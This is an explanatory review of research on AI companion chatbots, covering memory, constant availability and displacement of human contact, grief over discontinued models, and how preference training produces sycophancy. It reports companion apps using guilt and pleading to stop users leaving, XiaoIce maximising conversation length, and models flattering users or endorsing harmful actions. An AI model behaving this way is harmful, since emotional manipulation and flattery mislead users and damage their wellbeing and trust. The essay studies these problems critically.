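The experiments partly support this. Besides agreement, Jain and colleagues measured whether a model's explanations of political topics leaned towards a student's own politics. Giving the model the student's chats made no difference on average. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. *PersistBench* (2026) describes other ways stored details can cause mirroring. For example, a model with a stored note that the user is an expert can defer to her even when she is clearly wrong.

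But the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study also agreed more when the preceding conversation was with a different person, so part of what looks like reflection of the user is probably a general tendency to agree once the context becomes personal. A model has also learned from text by millions of other people, so it can suggest an explanation for the sister's behaviour that had never occurred to the woman.

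Developers can also make a chatbot less predictable on purpose. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, gave 22 adults a companion called Day for a month, without telling them at first that it had its own conversational aims. Day sometimes pressed for more detail about a feeling, and sometimes said it was bored and changed the subject. One participant said that it had "a mind of its own", while others felt pushed. At the end, the researchers showed participants Day's strategies and the profiles it had built of them. Some found this empowering, and others were disenchanted.

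The chatbot Day could surprise people, but it did so because its designers had instructed it to. When a friend changes the subject, they may really be bored, so the person talking can learn something about how long they have been going on. They can't learn this from a chatbot that changes the subject because a designer wrote boredom into its prompt.

### A shared past

Some young users treat what a chatbot has stored as the history of a relationship. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, written by people who were probably teenagers. They identify three things that make the relationship feel mutual: the companion answers what the user has just written, which gives the relationship a present; it carries details forward from earlier conversations, which gives the relationship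 a past; and it seems to be a particular individual.

A user's shared history with a companion makes the relationship vulnerable. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which users experienced forgotten details, model changes and outages as disruptions of a relationship rather than as technical faults. In their own material, people felt guilt, grief or distress even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers recommend letting users control what a companion stores and take their history with them when they leave.

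These posts can't show how common such feelings are, because the researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, and teenagers who use a companion for a fortnight and forget about it have little reason to post. A language model also guessed the posters' ages from clues such as mentions of school.

The shared past is also lopsided. When two friends reminisce, each remembers things the other has forgotten, and they may argue about what happened. The companion has only notes on the months the teenager lived through, and the company can change or delete them.

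### A month with memory and a month without

Kirk and colleagues tested whether memory matters to chatbot companionship in their four-week trial. They randomly assigned 999 people to a model with memory and 997 to one that started afresh each day. For the memory group, GPT-4o summarised every conversation, covering facts about the user, preferences, emotions, the model's advice and its claims about itself. It then combined these into weekly summaries. The software added the summaries to the model's instructions, along with a direction to use them.

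Participants noticed when the AI had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, the memory group averaged 83.6 out of 100 and the others 33.0. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional or social health. It shifted their view of the model slightly from tool towards friend, by 2.98 points on a 100-point scale, and made them 4.53 points readier to say that AI seems conscious. A relationship-seeking manner moved the same two ratings by 14.48 and 11.01 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no effect.

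If memory had made the model five points more engaging on average, the trial would very probably have detected it. Its comparison of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models involved fewer people, yet estimated the difference in engagingness to within about two points either way.

One possible reason for the null result is that there wasn't much to remember. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes over a month, and friends can talk for that long in an evening. The companions described in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied had often become part of daily life, and remembering a detail from months ago probably means more than remembering one from a few days ago.

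Memory may also have been of little use in these tasks. Participants picked a topic from a menu of 25 each day, and half of them debated British government policy. The statistical model estimates a single effect of memory across both kinds of conversation, so a benefit limited to people discussing their own troubles would appear at about half its true size.

A poor memory system is a less convincing explanation. The summaries covered both sides of the conversation, which is close to the fix that Bensal and colleagues recommend, and participants could tell that the chatbot had them. But participants may not have liked it when the chatbot brought up earlier conversations. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was far smaller than the leading systems even in 2025, and a stronger one might choose better moments to bring them up.

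Kirk and colleagues' own explanation is what they call an illusion of personalisation. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding version did. If a warm manner already makes people feel known, real memory has less to add.

These findings don't conflict with the sycophancy experiments, because those measured what models write and the trial measured how people feel about it. Someone could get more agreeable advice for a month, and even be worse off for it, without rating the chatbot any differently.

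The trial's result is also consistent with the distress of users whose companions forget them, because the participants without memory had never had it and so could not lose it. A better test would give everyone memory for six months and then switch it off for a randomly chosen half. An ethics committee might reasonably refuse to approve this, since it would deliberately cause the loss that users describe as grief.

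## Constant availability and time spent with other people

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving half of their participants a chatbot without it. Constant availability is harder to test this way, because a chatbot that was unavailable at night would be an unusual product. Researchers have instead compared heavy and light users of chatbots, and one team has paid people to stop using them.

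### What goes when nobody has to wait

Availability is one of the things users praise most readily. One reviewer in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* recommended Replika for when "you're feeling lonely and all your friends are busy". Some students in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* used Replika as a friend because it was always there, didn't judge them and was good at conversation.

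*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the chatbot's developers, reproduces parts of one man's chats with XiaoIce over about two months. After seven weeks he said that XiaoIce always answered within seconds and that he had never had such a feeling before. He told it not to stay up late, and it replied that it would go to bed. Two weeks later a woman turned him down, and he told XiaoIce. The developers write that by then he preferred to turn to XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to. They present this as a success, and perhaps it was one, but the chats don't show whether he also told a friend about the rejection.

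Having to wait to talk to someone can be useful. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister and has to wait until morning to tell a friend may have a bad night. She may also wake up less angry, or ring her sister before she talks to the friend. With a chatbot, she tells the story while she is at her angriest and gets an answer straight away.

A woman who talks to a chatbot at night instead of ringing a friend avoids imposing on the friend and owing her a favour. But owing a favour can keep a friendship going. If the friend had given up an hour's sleep for her, the woman would have a reason to ring next week and ask how she is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about practical requests in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. AI spares people the personal burden of asking someone for help, but may also deprive them of a conversation that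 would have done them good. They cite evidence that even minimal contact with other people can improve mood and give a sense of belonging.

Suppose a woman talks through a quarrel with a chatbot at midnight, while her friend is asleep. The chatbot takes time away from the friend only if the woman doesn't bother to call her in the morning because she has already talked the quarrel through.

### What companies count

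Microsoft judges XiaoIce by the number of turns per conversation, and this measure also guides what the chatbot does next. Zhou and colleagues treat a conversation as a series of choices. At each turn the software picks a reply or a skill, such as recommending a song, and the user's response supplies a reward. The software is designed to maximise the expected number of turns, so it may bring up a new topic when the conversation stalls.

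The developers average this number over one to six months because a shorter period would reward habits that can prolong a conversation but put users off coming back, such as repeatedly asking them what they mean. It would also penalise skills that finish a task quickly, which shorten the conversation but may bring the user back the next day. The long-run average is therefore a better measure of whether people like the product, but it would still rise if someone cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting.

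Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or adverts, so their developers have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. Across three collections of real chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

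The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and sent a goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

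De Freitas and colleagues take the Flourish result as a sign that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. But the audit can't show that anyone wrote the clingy replies on purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character playing a jealous boyfriend will probably object when the user leaves. A company that profits from longer conversations has little reason to prevent this.

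The researchers also tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply to the goodbye varied at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Negative reactions among those who wrote back |
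|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 | Not coded |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4% |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 33% |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 11% |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6% |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 21% |

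All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing from the chatbot, and anger helped explain the extra messages they sent under every tactic. Three quarters of the people whose replies the researchers coded repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot, Jessie, to take care of itself.

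The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so high because people barely engaged after a friendly goodbye. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds, too little to harm anyone's friendships. In a later experiment, such tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. Guilt played no detectable role, but these people had known the chatbot, Jessie, for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every day for a year may find it harder to leave.

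Some products can also make contact first. XiaoIce offered to let one user know when a singer he liked announced a concert. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, can do much more of this. For example, one of ChatGPT's email tasks could send the woman a summary of her sister's message before she thought of opening a chat. Lee and colleagues use "initiative" for a companion's proactive steps that deepen the relationship, and found that these affected how people saw their AI partners. When a friend writes first, the woman learns that the friend was thinking of her. She can't learn that from a message triggered by a timer or an email, although she may be glad to get it. She also no longer decides when each conversation begins.

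### Two predictions about time

Social displacement occurs when people give a technology time or requests that would otherwise have gone to other people. Robert Kraut, one of Zhao's co-authors, was already studying in the 1990s whether the internet reduced people's social involvement. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could displace contact. It could replace the person someone would have asked, as when a woman gets a recipe from ChatGPT that she would have got from her mother. It could also take over a task that would have involved contact with other people, such as work that someone would have discussed with a colleague. Both can happen even if the user doesn't want company from the chatbot.

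A competing view is that AI increases the time people spend together by saving them time on other tasks. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT to finish an afternoon's work in an hour could then have dinner with her sister.

If AI displaces time with other people, those who lose access to it should see more of others. If AI has been saving them time, they should work longer and see less of others. Chatbots may instead mostly fill hours when nobody else is around. Losing them would then leave social time much the same but remove any comfort they gave, such as the drop in loneliness that *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports after each session.

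### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which would also show use on a phone. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially.

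The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
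| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Two weeks without AI left people slightly less lonely than a shorter break did. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the shorter-break group about 53% of the time. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

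The paper's abstract also reports that time spent socialising rose significantly. The difference between the groups wasn't significant when averaged over the fortnight, but it widened significantly from day to day.

These results fit the displacement explanation better than the rival one. People without AI did not report working longer, and they had more contact with others. But the study didn't measure how much work they got done, so they may have done less in the same number of hours.

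In the 14-day group, 41.5% of participants' written comments described better social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on devices, which might not be specific to AI, since giving up a game could have the same effect.

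The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but daily hours of use made no difference. If hours lost to ChatGPT were the main problem, the heaviest users should have gained the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. For example, someone who has spent two years asking ChatGPT what to cook may no longer think to ask her mother.

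The payments make the results harder to generalise. Everyone in the study had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depended on a chatbot for company might have refused, so the sample probably leaves out some of the people who would miss it most. The 14-day group could also earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, but if the extra money had simply cheered people up, their emotional state should have improved too.

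A bigger worry is that participants knew how long they had to abstain. Those who gave up AI for two weeks, and had to report almost every day how many people they had dealt with, may have guessed what the researchers expected. They may then have counted more carefully or made more of an effort to see people. The comparison group's one-day break reduces this problem but can't remove it.

All the social outcomes were self-reported, and the study's findings on AI use are a reason for caution about self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment, people from the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the others did, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups' use didn't differ significantly. The self-reports may still be right, because the records cover fewer people and only one product.

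Dropout was also uneven, with 85.9% of the 14-day group finishing the study compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, probably because the 14-day group had more money at stake. If people with busy social lives were the most likely to quit when the reward was only $5.71, those left in the one-day group would be lonelier than the original group, and two weeks without AI would look better than it was. If the loneliest people quit, two weeks without AI would look worse than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data for differences they had measured, but this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. However, nearly a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had used AI at some point, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

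The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, at −0.16 among the 442 people who answered again. They may have kept up new habits, such as ringing a sister, but a second round of dropout could also have affected the result. The researchers had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Estimates of effects this small often shrink in repeat studies, so repeating this one would be very useful. The money for participants came from an OpenAI grant, so the funding is unlikely to have biased the study against ChatGPT.

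### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who were much more likely to want company from a chatbot. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

Heavy use tended to continue and to become more personal. A year later, people who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start still used it more intensively (β = 0.43), used it more for companionship (0.32) and told it more about themselves (0.28). These links held after the researchers accounted for how much people had initially used it for companionship and confided in it.

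At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that the results support displacement, meaning that chatbot use replaces some of the time people spend with others.

The researchers measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey. They adjusted for well-being at the start but had not asked about in-person contact a year earlier, so they couldn't check whether anyone's social life had shrunk. Character.AI may have taken up evenings that people used to spend with friends. Or a user may have started chatting more because she had moved to a town where she knew nobody. Depression could also make someone both see fewer people and use a chatbot more.

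The study found no significant direct link between Character.AI use at the start and well-being a year later (β = −0.03 or −0.04). It found only indirect links, through the use that people reported at follow-up. The indirect link through in-person contact is also tiny. Multiplying the link between chatbot use and contact (−0.17) by the link between contact and well-being (about 0.14) gives about −0.02. On the researchers' interpretation, a person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they see fewer people.

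Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their sample, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the site used to recruit them. Of the roughly 480 people they could still have reached, 439 answered. Those who came back had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically.

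A third survey could show whether people's time with friends fell in the months after their chatbot use rose. That pattern would make the claim that chatbot use displaces time with friends much more convincing.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups.

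Participants in every group talked to ChatGPT, including those in the text and free-choice conditions, which the researchers call controls. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, which the researchers define as feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being apart from it. But participants chose how long to talk, so these findings are correlations, even though they come from an experiment. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so these conversations can hardly have replaced much time with friends. It seems likelier that people with fewer social plans talked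 for longer, or that those who talked longest in the trial also relied more on chatbots outside it.

In the randomised comparisons, after allowing for time spent, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who typed, and people with personal topics were less dependent than people with a free choice. With heavier use, the advantages of voice tended to fade, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising than text. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people talked, so allowing for time means comparing people who may differ in other ways. This weakens the evidence that the type of chatbot caused these differences. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

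In the text groups of Fang and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT sometimes encouraged contact with other people. An automated classifier judged that about 23% of its messages reminded participants of the value of human connection and about 15% suggested social activities. Participants had to start the daily conversations themselves, so the trial can't show what happens when a chatbot writes first.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a three-week trial in which some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days, while a control group played word games. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effects on their relationships. After one week and after two, the chatbot users felt a stronger desire to connect with other people. This may be because the chats made them more interested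 in conversation or because they found the chats unsatisfying.

The trial that gave people a companion found no change in their social lives, but the experiment that took AI away from people who mostly used it for work did. Habit may explain the difference. Using a chatbot for ten minutes a day for three weeks changes little for people who already manage without one, whereas long-standing users may rely on one for dozens of small decisions. Neither study provides much evidence about the heaviest companion users. Smith and colleagues cite a small survey of 19 Replika users who talked to it for an average of two to three hours a day, which could displace far more time with other people.

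### When the chatbot goes away

A chatbot is constantly available only as long as its company keeps it running in the same form. In February 2023, Replika's company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data over reports that minors could see sexual content. Companions that had previously engaged in erotic role-play now suggested changing the subject.

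*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Replika forum posts from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. The share containing words or phrases about poor mental health rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). Negative posts didn't rise in the same way at that time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update. But automatic counts like these are crude. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled sad, they found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

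In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. They rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They didn't expect losing Replika to disappoint them significantly more than losing a favourite app or car, which suggests that by mourning they meant more than disappointment. The researchers recruited them through Replika's official communities, and about half saw Replika as a partner, so less devoted users would probably expect to mourn less.

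The companion app Soulmate shut down. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes a study by Banks in which users spoke of deletion, departure and death. Some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Others felt that their companion belonged to that app and mourned it as permanently dead. The study examined people's accounts in depth, so it shows what such grief is like but not how many users felt it.

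General-purpose assistants can disappear too. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Users had protested the removal under a hashtag, and Lai collected 1,482 posts that used it over nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate, so the 27% doesn't show how common this attachment is among ChatGPT users in general.

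GPT-4o's return was temporary. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts from the protest, roughly 57,000, by theme. About 15% dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o, including companionship and loss but also creative work and practical help. Many others dealt with users' rights or OpenAI's handling of the change.

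The Replika change seems to have upset users more than the switch to GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a comparison of Reddit posts in which Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users and more often mentioned the total loss of their companion's persona. This is consistent with many people using ChatGPT only for tasks. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

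Unlike the loss of a friend, the loss of a chatbot happens to all users of a model at once, at a time a company chooses. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains that the loss can also be ambiguous, because the companion may still answer under the same name after an update has changed how it behaves. Other people may not take the grief seriously either. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) applies the term "disenfranchised grief", meaning grief that society doesn't recognise, and suggests that users may play down their distress because they expect others to judge them. If the woman's dog died, she could tell her friend, but she might hesitate to mention a software update, particularly if she had stopped ringing her friend because the chatbot was always there.

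A company can soften the loss by letting users restore the old version, as Replika's did in March 2023 for people who had joined before the change. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 320 users of AI companions. About half imagined that an update had made their companion cold towards them. Their expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without the option to restore the old version and 39 with it. The others imagined an update that changed nothing, and their expected mourning averaged 8 without the option and 16 with it. The researchers suspect that the option made people wonder whether something had changed.

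## Why chatbots agree with their users, and how often

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy and have found milder forms of it in most chatbots they have tested. It seems to come partly from how companies train chatbots on people's preferences.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she called her sister selfish and hung up on her. The chatbot could give a flattering answer, that she had every right to be angry, or an honest answer, that her anger makes sense but hanging up probably hurt her sister. Suppose also that the model is equally likely to give either answer before preference training. The training has three steps.

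1. The company shows raters pairs of answers to the same message and asks which they prefer. Say that 60% choose the flattering answer.
2. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts the raters' choices. The usual formula is P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.
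3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Without it, the chatbot might end up writing strange text that happens to score well.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse its ideal result, which has an exact formula:

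new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) With β = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. Odds that were even before tuning become 58 to 1, so the tuned model flatters the woman about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the honest answer.

The result depends heavily on β, and also on how often the model flattered before training. With β = 1, the model would flatter her 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, a model that had flattered only 1% of the time would end up at about 37%. If 60% of raters had preferred the honest answer, the same training would have cut flattery from 50% to under 2%.

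Real training is more complicated than this example. A chatbot can write countless answers to the woman, and raters also care whether an answer is clear, useful and true. Even if raters prefer flattery in most comparisons, it may not earn more reward on average. Suppose a flattering answer beats each of nine honest answers 60% of the time, but loses to a tenth, brilliant honest answer 99% of the time. The tenth answer's score is high enough to lift the honest answers' average above the flattering answer's score. Reward models also learn from a limited number of comparisons, companies add other reward signals, and training stops short of the ideal solution. The 98% figure therefore doesn't predict how any actual product will behave, but the example behind it shows how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit.

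Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favour agreement. For each factual question where the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where the reward models had favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

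### Whether raters prefer agreement

The best-known early evidence on raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then worked out which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

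They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the researchers had picked the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

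Reinforcement learning is only one cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during this stage of Claude 2's training, but the model was already sycophantic when the stage began. Some of that sycophancy probably came from the text and sample answers used earlier in training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recently re-examined raters' choices in three datasets of human preferences. They compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and by only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so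 rewarding it did no harm in those cases.

The results are less reassuring for messages like the woman's. When users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who try out models and pick the answer they like. Someone who has just described their own quarrel may not be the best judge of whether the reply was too kind. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the messages will produce more sycophancy than training on outsiders' ratings, but they haven't tested this.

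Companies can also replace human raters with another AI model, but its grading rules may encourage agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness told the grader to reward answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on rules that emphasised such qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, especially since the researchers had searched for qualities likely to cause problems. Among twenty qualities picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

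### The GPT-4o update

The update that OpenAI withdrew had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of their own ChatGPT conversations, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't report testing this by retraining the model without the thumbs data.

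The update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

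OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' feedback. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because many of them like it. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't paid much attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

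### Friendly training and false beliefs

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly, particularly when they sell them as companions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this training can make chatbots agree with users more, even when no raters choose between answers. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

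The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

To rule out other explanations, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone didn't cause the errors. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

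One weakness is that the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, so the rewritten replies may have taught the models to validate people as well as to be friendly. It is hard to say how much effect a friendly tone would have without the validation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the two go together in human conversation, where people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and that models learn them together. They don't claim that every way of making a chatbot warm has this effect, but they expect many makers of companion apps to use training methods like theirs.

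### Agreement without a right answer

Unlike whether the Earth is flat, whether the woman should apologise to her sister may have no right answer. A chatbot can also flatter her by contradicting her. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, it might reply that she did what was right for her, which rejects her claim but tells her what she probably hoped to hear.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image. To measure it, they use the action endorsement rate:

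action endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action / (replies that affirm it + replies that don't)

These agreement rates exclude replies that take no explicit position. If 100 people describe a quarrel and a chatbot sides with 30 of them, criticises 10 and gives the other 60 general tips, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three collections of text. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice, along with human replies. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. The third had 6,560 statements about actions that could harm the user or someone else, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

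On the advice requests, the human endorsement rate was 39%, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, though this collection had no human replies for comparison.

The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title gives figures for each model. The table shows some of them.

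| Who replied | Endorsed the action, advice requests | Took no explicit position, advice requests | Endorsed the action, harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39% | 68% | No data |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 77% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 58% | 71% |

The table shows results for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. Going back to an earlier version may have removed the worst of the flattery, but an earlier version could still endorse users' actions in nine out of ten cases where it took a position.

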